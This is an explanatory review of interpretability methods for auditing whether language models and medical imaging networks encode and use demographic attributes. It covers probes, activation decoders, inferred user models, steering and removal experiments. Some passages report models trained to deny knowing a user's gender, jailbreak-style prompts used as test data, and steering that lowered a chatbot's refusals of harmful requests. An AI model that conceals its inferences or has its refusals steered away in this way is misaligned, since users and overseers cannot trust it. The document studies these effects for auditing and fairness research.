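An auditor who tries every layer and attention head will probably find a good score somewhere by luck. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold produced at least one false alarm in 83 to 95% of cases. A stricter test, corrected for the number of attempts, reduced this to 3% or less.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured how far apart groups' activations were at 1,089 locations in the open model Mistral-7B. At each location, Robbani correlated those distances with how differently the same groups answer US opinion surveys. To see what chance could produce, Robbani repeatedly shuffled the group labels, reran the analysis and recorded the highest correlation. In 95% of these shuffled runs, the best attention head's correlation was below a threshold of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. With the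 real labels, the highest correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and each exceeded its own threshold.

The real maxima were still inflated. When Robbani chose the location using some of the data and measured the correlation there on the rest, it fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for age combined with political party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race combined with religion. Robbani also removed the part of the match that similarity between the group words could explain. One attention head still showed a clear match for five of the six pairs of attributes, with race and religion again the exception.

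A probe that passes all these checks is good evidence that the model encodes the attribute. A later section covers whether the model also uses it.

### Labels, small groups and missing categories

The quality of its labels limits how good a probe can be. Liu and colleagues treat recorded race as an administrative category because hospitals' race fields can be incomplete and noisy, and they dropped patients whose race was unknown. A probe trained on such labels predicts what someone entered on a form. An auditor without records might instead infer race from surnames and postcodes. The probe would then partly learn the auditor's rule, and the postcode-only classifier would look strong because postcodes helped determine the labels.

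Small groups limit what an auditor can test. The probes in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) did poorly on real chatbot conversations, and the study had few participants who were non-binary, Muslim, Black or widowed. To compare two groups fairly, the researchers randomly discarded members of the larger one until the sizes matched, so the size of the smaller group limited the sample.

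Intersecting groups are even smaller. Robbani set a minimum of 30 survey respondents for each combination, such as Asian and Hindu. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate of a probe's accuracy. If the probe is right about 24 of 30 people, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

The categories can also fail to match how people identify. Because the softmax probabilities sum to 1, the standard probe treats each person as belonging to exactly one listed group. Someone with a Black parent and a White parent has to count as Black, White or "other". *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* left out participants who chose "Other" or did not disclose an attribute, and Klein's biographies recorded only two genders, so high scores in such studies are not evidence about the people they leave out.

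A probe also cannot detect an attribute that nobody has labelled, so an auditor who tests only for race, gender and age and finds nothing has learned nothing about disability or caste.

### Decoders that answer in words

Some researchers have trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, so the auditor doesn't have to label an attribute in advance. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a copy of the audited model to do this. It takes activations from a middle layer of the original, inserts them at the copy's input, and adds a question such as "What biases does the LLM have of the user?"

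To train this decoder, they gave the original model an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, followed by an ordinary request. They then asked the decoder how the assistant would speak and trained it to answer "Like a pirate". In some examples, they gave the decoder only the activations from the ordinary request, so that it couldn't copy the instruction.

The decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points on six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues repeated these tests in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), adding a baseline without activations. Decoders scored 64% with Llama and 61% with Ministral, another open model. The same two models scored 64% and 68% from the original text alone. Further experiments suggested that decoders often answer from their own knowledge.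 A decoder given activations from Lakisha's application might recover her name and supply the racial association itself, even if the audited model had not made it.

That explanation does not cover every result. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a more varied set of about a million examples. They tested one on models that other researchers had trained to assume the user was a particular gender but deny knowing it. The prompts did not reveal the gender, yet the decoder identified it more accurately than earlier methods that examined the models' internals.

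Decoders make other mistakes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes answers that are false or too vague to check, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes failures to detect particular concepts. An auditor therefore cannot treat a decoder's failure to mention race as evidence that the model does not encode it.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models with a secret word to test ways of judging how far to trust a decoder's answer. If the auditor can list the possible answers, they recommend having the decoder score each one. For free-text answers, the best guide to reliability was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Listing the answers requires the auditor to know what to look for, a limitation decoders were supposed to remove. Free-text answers are more useful as leads. If a decoder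 keeps mentioning an applicant's religion, the auditor can label files by religion, train a probe, and run the same comparisons as for the loan probe.

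## What chatbots infer about their users

If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a chatbot may give the rate for the euro, even though the user never said where they live. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce the "user model", a language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. The same kind of inference could lead a chatbot to give people different advice if it infers that they are women or that they are poor, even when they have not said so.

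Unlike many loan files, conversations rarely include a record of the person's group, so researchers first have to decide what would count as a correct reading of the activations.

In an early project, Chen and colleagues had a language model write conversations for users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes to recover that attribute, using the one they had specified as the label. They showed users the probes' readings on a dashboard, where users could also change them. Their later study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, reports directions that represent such user attributes in the residual streams of several open-weight chatbots.

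Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the language model that wrote the early conversations conveyed users' attributes mostly through stereotypes. If the simulated women talk about clothes and the simulated men about cars, a probe can predict gender accurately by detecting the topic, even if the chatbot has inferred nothing about the user.

### When the topic contradicts the user

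Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates so they could control separately whether users stated an identity and whether they mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group. Each simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times, about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Bread and water were neutral items, while miso soup was associated with Asian users and beer with men. The 13 groups covered four age bands, three genders, four races, and high and low socioeconomic status.

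| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States no identity | Neutral | 250 |
| States no identity | Stereotyped for one group | 3,000 |
| States an identity | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States an identity | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

To find out what the model had inferred about a user, the researchers paused the conversation, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the model's activations. They had trained their probes only on introductions, with an extra "no information" class for introductions that gave no such information. They also checked which group the model rated as the most probable ending of the sentence. They questioned the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, such as by asking for a story about the user.

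When users didn't state their race but talked about topics associated with Asian people, the probe classed them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Asking the models directly revealed almost none of this, since they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

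The effect was weaker when users stated their identity, but it still sometimes occurred. In Gemma, for several kinds of clash between a stated identity and a stereotype, including those where the user had said they were White or non-binary, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39%. Llama's probe matched the stated identity more often, but still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers were also affected. After a clash over gender, it mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 8 to 26% of its answers to indirect questions.

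The added sentence makes the probe results harder to interpret because it prompts the model for a guess about race at the moment of measurement. The activations may therefore hold a guess that played no part in the conversation until then. Some guesses were also strange, with the readings for both Gemma and Llama drifting towards "child" when users stated no age and kept to neutral topics. The festival story is better evidence of an assumption about the user, because nobody had asked the model to name a race.

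To correct the clashes, the researchers multiplied the probe's weights for the stated group by a constant and added the result to the activations in some layers. The stated group then became the most probable ending in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did so in every conversation. When the constant was too large, the answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name.

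The same method mostly failed for users who had not stated their identity. Steering towards "no information" even made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions. This may be because the probe learned the "no information" class from greetings that did not state an identity. Its direction may represent only the absence of such a statement, so steering along it may not change what the models associate with miso soup. The failure matters in practice because a provider can steer towards the right identity only for users who have disclosed it.

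### Beliefs that show in later answers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used the chatbot's behaviour to define the correct reading of its internal computations. They asked it follow-up questions whose answers depend on who is asking, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, the answer shows that it has inferred that the user lives in Japan. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each answer by the user attribute it implied.

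For training data, the researchers wrote system prompts (instructions the chatbot sees before the conversation), each conveying one of 80 user attributes, such as gender or how often the user exercises. They kept an example only if the chatbot's answers revealed the intended attribute, which left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 110,000 for the 70B version. They then trained a LatentQA decoder, which answers questions in words about the chatbot's activations. They gave it activations only from the user's message so that it could not read the attribute directly from the system prompt.

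The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their gender. To find which gender Llama-3.1-8B had inferred for each user, the researchers asked it to write a Wikipedia information box and an obituary for that user, and kept the conversations where both implied the same gender. The decoder's prediction matched this implied gender 73% of the time and the participant's report 61% of the time. Llama's answer when asked directly matched the participant's report 56% of the time.

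A decoder that reads the model's inference, including its mistakes, should agree more with the revealed gender. A linear probe trained on participants' real gender predicted the revealed belief less well. If a chatbot mistakes a woman for a man and advises her accordingly, an auditor who groups users only by their real gender may miss why the answers she receives differ.

Still, 61% is a modest score. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that, on a slightly different selection of the same conversations, always naming the most common gender would be right 49.8% of the time. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was right 58.6% of the time when asked directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, Choi and colleagues' decoder reached only 47%, but direct questions did far worse, at 26% for free answers and 6% for multiple choice.

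Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure, because the question itself can bias the answer. When the researchers asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They found only two questions without a strong bias, and those worked only for gender and only in the 8B model.

To test for causation, the researchers changed the activations in small steps until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then let the chatbot continue from the altered activations. With a decoder that read every layer, the chatbot's gender assumptions changed along with the decoder's answer. With a decoder that read a single middle layer, the answer was just as easy to change, but the chatbot's behaviour changed much less, even though the two decoders read attributes about equally accurately. The researchers also amplified small sets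 of neurons linked to France, India and South Korea, and the decoder's answers tracked the resulting changes in the chatbot's output.

### A vector for reading and rewriting the user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one representation for both jobs. To get labels from the model itself, they asked it multiple-choice questions about the user for each conversation *c* and each of 13 attributes *a*. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the answer probabilities to get *b*ₐ(*c*), a distribution over the attribute's possible values, such as low, middle and high income.

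They then ran the model on the conversation alone and took the activation *h* at the last token of one layer. A matrix *A*, the read map, compresses *h* to a vector of 128 numbers:

*v* = *Ah*

A second copy of the model receives a multiple-choice question without the conversation. Another matrix *B*, the write map, adds the vector to that copy's activation *h*ₛ:

*h*ₛ′ = *h*ₛ + *Bv*

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only *A* and *B* to bring the second copy's answers as close as possible to *b*ₐ(*c*). It does this by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second copy isn't given the conversation, so all the information about the user that it needs has to pass through *v*, and the write map has to put this information where it affects the answers.

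To change the user's inferred gender from male to female, the researchers took the average *v* for users the model inferred to be female, subtracted the average for those it inferred to be male, and added the difference through *B*. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between average raw activations, and with random directions of the same size. The table shows what share of the multiple-choice answers about the user changed.

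| Model | Through *v* and *B* | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because *A* and *B* had been trained to control answers to this kind of question and ordinary steering had not. Even so, ordinary steering barely beat a random push in Llama, so an auditor who used it and saw no change in the advice could not conclude that the model ignores the attribute. The steering may not have changed what the model inferred about the user.

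The more effective method had large side effects. When the researchers targeted one attribute in Llama, answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average. If an auditor lowers a user's inferred income and the chatbot starts to suggest cheaper trips, the inferred age or education may also have changed, and either could explain the new suggestions. Some of these side effects may occur because the model associates some attributes with each other, such as income and education. To conclude that one attribute caused a change in the chatbot's behavior, an auditor would have to measure the others after each intervention.

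An experiment on refusals shows that the vector affects more than multiple-choice answers. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues changed the inferred intent of the user from adversarial to benign, without changing the requests, refusals fell to 62%. Changes of the same size in random directions lowered refusals to 87%, so roughly 11 of the 36 points could come from disturbing the model in any way. Changing the inferred gender from female to male also lowered refusals to 87%, the same as the random changes, so there was no sign that Llama refuses such requests more readily from women.

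The three models represented users in partly compatible ways. After fitting a rotation between two models' vectors, the researchers could transfer one model's inference about a user to the other in 53 to 54% of the cases where the two inferences differed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Because the transfer fails almost half the time, it is too unreliable to justify auditing an open model in place of a closed one.

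### Why probes trained on stated cues fail on natural text

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated identities, as in Neplenbroek and colleagues' work, also work on natural text. They wrote statements such as "I don't have much money", put them before unrelated tasks, and trained probes on the activations. They then tested the probes on about 27,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection and 31,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

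The scores below are macro-F1 ranges across the three models. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.34. It weights each group equally, so a probe cannot score well by always predicting the most common group.

| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A probe could get these near-perfect scores just by recognising sentences from its training data. Each group had only four fixed statements, and the same four appeared in training and testing, attached to different tasks. This is an extreme case of the problem in Hai and Li's experiments, where explicit group markers produced perfect scores.

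Natural text lacks a plain statement such as "I don't have much money." Any evidence about income is scattered across what people ask for, how they write and what they mention in passing. If the model represents income inferred from such evidence along different directions from stated income, probe weights that detect the statement will pick up little of the inference. The probes also ranked users poorly, with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.66, so a badly placed cut-off between groups cannot explain their failure.

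The labels also changed between the two tests, which may explain part of the drop. Labels for the written statements came from the statements themselves, while labels for natural text were the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. Only the probes trained on natural text had learned from such answers.

Those labels are the model's answers about its users, and they may be wrong. A score of 0.70 means that a probe can often predict those answers. The answers can be the right target for an audit of treatment, since a chatbot can act only on what it has inferred. But a multiple-choice question forces the model to answer even when it has made no clear inference. Llama placed 94% of the users at university level. On average, only 72 to 78% of the reworded and reordered versions of a question produced the most common answer, so some of the labels are close to arbitrary.

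Probes trained on stated cues can also work on indirect ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. The messages also included details about other people, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probe had to attach each attribute to the right person. In the French model Magistral, these probes separated male from female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames more common among Black Americans from those more common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. When users of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B mentioned only their occupation, the probe's gender readings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation.

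Both results can hold, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested short, artificial messages with a single strong cue and leave open whether their findings extend to ordinary conversations. A name indicates gender much more clearly than a request for help with a spreadsheet does. A probe's score therefore applies to the kind of text used to test it, so an auditor of a bank's chatbot should test the probe on real messages from the bank's customers.

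As an earlier section described, the results of output audits also depend on the choice of cue. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, which tests six kinds of cue on seven models. They caution especially against relying on a single, very explicit cue that real users seldom give.

### Differences in the service users receive

Cues about identity can change what a chatbot recommends. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the user hinted at their identity, such as by mentioning Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was White changed them in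 none. The recommendations tended to change more when the activations differed more between the two dialogues in a pair, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

In three of the models, Yan and colleagues then removed the direction associated with one kind of hint. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, race and age stereotypes fell together. Telling the models to ignore demographics usually had less effect, and in Mistral it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

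These results do not establish that the models inferred anyone's race. A chatbot might suggest films about Black history because it has classed the user as Black or because the conversation was already about Kwanzaa, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. A different list is also not necessarily worse, since a child is probably better served by children's films.

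The stakes are higher for career advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its instructions included a note about the user's favourite sports, it chose the stereotypically male occupation from a pair in 82.7% of cases if the sports were associated with men and 62.5% if they were associated with women. The researchers could not read GPT-5's activations, so the gap could come from an inferred gender or from a direct association between sports and jobs.

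Group differences look less alarming in tests that use real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added the same set of questions to the end of tens of thousands of real conversations with people who had reported their demographics. The set had 50 questions in each of five areas, including salaries, medical care and state benefits. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the areas with yes-or-no questions, the average gaps ranged from 0.75 to 2.5 percentage points.

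Advice differed much more between individual conversations than between demographic groups, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points elsewhere. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. For example, whether someone had discussed a job search or a trip affected the suggested salary more than their age or gender. The probes performed weakly on these conversations, mostly scoring below 0.3 in macro-F1, which suggests that the models may not have clearly represented the user's group. Even if group averages barely differ, a person who gets a low salary figure because they had been chatting about holidays has still received poor advice.

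Most of these experiments measured what the chatbot recommended: a film, an occupation, a yes or no, or a sum of money. They did not measure whether it explained a medical symptom correctly and completely, or whether it put equal work into different users' code. The closest evidence comes from an early project by Chen and colleagues. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, the project found that users assumed to be men received longer and more detailed answers than those assumed to be women. Length is only a rough guide to quality, however.

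The experiments also gave the model at most one conversation, while commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and in 2025 it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. An inference that is too weak to detect after one chat about holidays might be strong after a year of such chats. Researchers would need long histories from people willing to report their own demographics, and someone other than the chatbot to grade the answers, to find out whether such inferences affect the quality of help.

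## Whether encoding a group attribute predicts unequal treatment

A probe can read race from a model's activations even if the model doesn't treat people of different races differently. An invented model with only two activations per applicant, *x*₁ and *x*₂, shows why. The model's last layer adds them to get the decision margin, while an auditor's probe for race subtracts *x*₂ from *x*₁.

| Applicant | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Margin (*x*₁ + *x*₂) | Probe (*x*₁ − *x*₂) |
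|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, strong file | 2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Black, strong file | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| White, weak file | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Black, weak file | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probe identifies everyone's race, yet applicants with equally good files get the same margin. If the last layer computed *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ instead, the activations and the probe's accuracy would not change, but each Black applicant's margin would be 1 lower than that of the White applicant with an equally good file.

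The auditor can tell the two models apart by replacing both activations with their average, which removes the racial information. This changes no margin in the first model, but it eliminates the gap between Black and White applicants in the second.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a general test. They tried it on six grammatical properties of words in BERT, a model trained to guess hidden words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

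Deleting any directions does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows four of the six properties. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
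| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase quite well compared with the 59% accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt performance.

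That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on six properties and compares accuracies on tasks of very different difficulty. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly all the information in them, whichever directions are removed. The phrase result is a clearer counterexample to the idea that a model must use what it encodes.

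Even that result depended on the task. In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. An auditor who finds that a loan model doesn't use race on one kind of prompt would therefore have to repeat the test on other kinds.

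### An accurate map of groups that barely affects the answers

Robbani, whose search through 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B is described in the section on probes, tested how a model's encoding of demographic groups relates to its use of that information. The model's task was to predict how members of a group would answer opinion surveys. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. The groups' real answers came from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States.

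The search compared distances between the model's internal representations of groups with distances between the groups' survey answers. The survey measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance one group's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the other's. The internal distances came from prompts that stated only an identity. The correlation shows whether the two sets of distances rank the pairs of groups in the same order.

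An invented example with three groups and two attention heads shows what this comparison adds to a probe.

| Pair of groups | Distance in surveys | Distance at head 1 | Distance at head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats, older Democrats | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Young Democrats, young Republicans | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Older Democrats, young Republicans | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The distances at head 1 rank the pairs in the same order as the surveys, so the rank correlation is 1. At head 2, the two groups of Democrats are furthest apart, and the correlation is −0.5. A probe could still tell the three groups apart at either head, because none of the distances is zero. With three pairs, one random ordering in six would match the surveys perfectly. The real comparisons used between 153 and 528 pairs for each combination of attributes.

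In Mistral-7B, the corrected correlations reached 0.63, and the attention head that matched the surveys for nearly every combination of attributes was in layer 11. The model therefore represents fairly well how American groups differ in their opinions.

The model's answers hardly depended on the identity in the prompt. When Robbani replaced the entire identity, the predictions moved towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, less than 2% of their typical error of 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping the ages moved the prediction by only 1.7 points. The predictions of a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions changed almost as little. These figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters, so free-text answers might depend more on identity.

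This lack of response to identity is a failure in a model that simulates surveys, but it would be welcome in one that screens loan applications. An auditor who looked only at the map would have expected identity to affect the model's output.

### Where identity did affect the answers

Robbani used activation patching to locate the small effect that remained. Working one layer at a time, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads at the token that named the identity with those from another group's prompt.

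The clearest effect was at layer 11 for groups defined by race and political ideology. The patch produced 42% of the shift caused by replacing the whole identity, and an effect this consistent would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tests. But this combination had the second-worst map, with a corrected correlation of only 0.30 to 0.41. Age combined with party had one of the best maps, but its effect at layer 11 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

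The map records how far apart groups are, averaged over hundreds of questions. It affects an answer only if later layers turn the difference between two groups into a different choice on that particular question, and a good map does not guarantee that they do. Changing the identity also affected predictions most for race and ideology, by 9.2% of their error compared with 1.6% for religion and party, so there was a larger effect to find.

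That cannot be the full explanation. On the questions used for patching, changing education and income moved the answers slightly more, but no single layer accounted for the effect. The information may be spread over several layers, in which case replacing one leaves the others intact. The map also changed with the prompt. For education and income, its correlation with the surveys fell from 0.67 to 0.10 when the prompt included a survey question. The experiment can show that a model may have a good map without using it strongly, but six combinations of attributes, with twelve pairs of groups for each, are too few to establish what determines how strongly the model uses it.

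Patching only the layer 11 head with the good map never reliably shifted predictions toward the target group's real answers. In all twelve race and religion pairs, it moved predictions away from those answers more than a control patch did. So the place where a group is easiest to decode may be a poor place to intervene.

Robbani also trained a probe on that head's 128 numbers to predict each group's survey answers directly, and tested it on groups absent from its training data. Its predictions were 21 to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own, but simply predicting the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. The probe's improvement over the model is therefore not good evidence of hidden knowledge about groups. When the task was to rank the groups on a given question, the probe's correlation with the true order was between −0.05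 and 0.07, while the highest possible correlation was about 0.8. The probe had learned how Americans in general answer each question, but almost nothing about which groups differ on it.

### Race in chest X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging have tested whether encoding race predicts unequal diagnoses, using inputs that never state the patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks reached an AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

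Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build combined reached 0.65, so these obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to recognise race. Networks could still recognise it from one ninth of an image, or from images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that this ability creates an "enormous risk" for any use of such models. Results may differ for other types of scan. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately, were unreliable at other institutions, and seemed to rely on known correlates of race.

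Researchers had trained these networks to recognise race. The concern in diagnosis is that a network trained only to find disease might also learn to recognise race and use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined the usual test for this, a probe for race on the features that feed the disease model's last layer. They ran it on four networks with the same architecture but different training, using X-rays from a Stanford hospital.

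| What the network had learned before the test | AUC for White | AUC for Asian | AUC for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from patients of all three groups | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had not been trained on X-rays did as well on the test as the disease models did. Its features for telling dogs from cars can also separate X-rays by race when a probe combines them for that purpose. The score of 0.78 therefore can't show that training a model to detect disease caused it to encode any information about race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on race.

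The disease model's error rates did differ between groups. With the same threshold for everyone, it wrongly declared 23% of scans from ill Black patients free of disease, compared with 20% for White patients. This gap disappeared when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to balance the groups by size, age and rate of disease. Even after resampling, however, the model detected 72% of cases of pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model was using race, and suggested that biased diagnoses in the training labels might be one cause.

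### Models that encode more and models that encode less

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a much closer link between encoding and unequal errors. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease label, the training method and the settings. They measured how well a probe could read patients' age, race and sex from the networks, and how much error rates differed between groups.

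For a given disease label, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in those detecting effusions, and 0.59 for sex in those detecting collapsed lungs.

This is compatible with the Stanford results. A probe score of 0.78 means little by itself, because an irrelevant network can match it. But among networks trained for the same task on the same data, a higher score can indicate that training put more weight on the attribute. The correlation does not establish that encoding caused the gaps, since a setting such as the learning rate could affect both.

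Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, had already tested causation more directly by changing how strongly a network encodes age. They gave a network for detecting effusions a second output that predicted the patient's age. They varied the sign and size of the training signal from that output to make the network encode age more or less strongly. They did this with three versions of the training data.

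In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average, and networks that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair. This relationship became strong when the researchers increased the age difference to eleven years and disappeared when they removed it. Networks with about the same probe score for age differed greatly in how unequal their performance was. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on the balanced data, where age did not help to predict disease, and by 47% per decade after training on the biased data, where it did.

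Brown and colleagues found that networks detecting an enlarged heart were less fair when they encoded race more strongly, and that some fairer versions were just as accurate. This pattern did not hold for a skin-disease model that encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Changing how strongly the model encoded age had no systematic effect on that gap.

### What happens at a new hospital

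Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston networks on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy carried over fairly well, but fairness did not. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. In the five combinations where the correlation was negative, the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be among the less fair elsewhere.

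A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Over 42 test settings, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. One plausible reason is that the relationship between age or race and disease varies between hospitals. A network can have a small gap in Boston because several dependencies on age happen to cancel out there, but they may not in Madrid or Hanoi. A network with little information about age is less likely to have this problem.

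### Removing race from X-ray models

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that a leading chest X-ray model encoded patients' demographics much better than radiologists could recognise them, and that its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the encoding of demographics explains the larger differences in missed disease.

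They used 230,697 X-rays, ten findings such as pneumonia, and 24 patient attributes, including 20 other illnesses. For each attribute, they removed from a network's features all the information a linear model could use to predict it, trained a new classifier on what remained, and measured how much accuracy dropped. The table gives averages over six networks.

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Accuracy lost after removal (AUC) |
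|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three attributes, heart failure was the hardest to read from the classifier's internal computations, but the classifier depended on it most. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect, so information about it can help a classifier detect those findings. In general, the strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in accuracy lost, and the strength of its encoding explained almost none of the rest.

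Removing race also barely changed the differences in performance between racial groups. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Part of that gap may be noise, because the highest and lowest of four estimates will differ even if the true values are equal.

Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, whereas Elazar and colleagues kept BERT's original output layer. The new classifier could make up for the lost information with something correlated, which limits the experiment's value for an audit. The result shows that a classifier can find disease almost as well without the linear trace of race, but not that the original classifier made no use of that trace.

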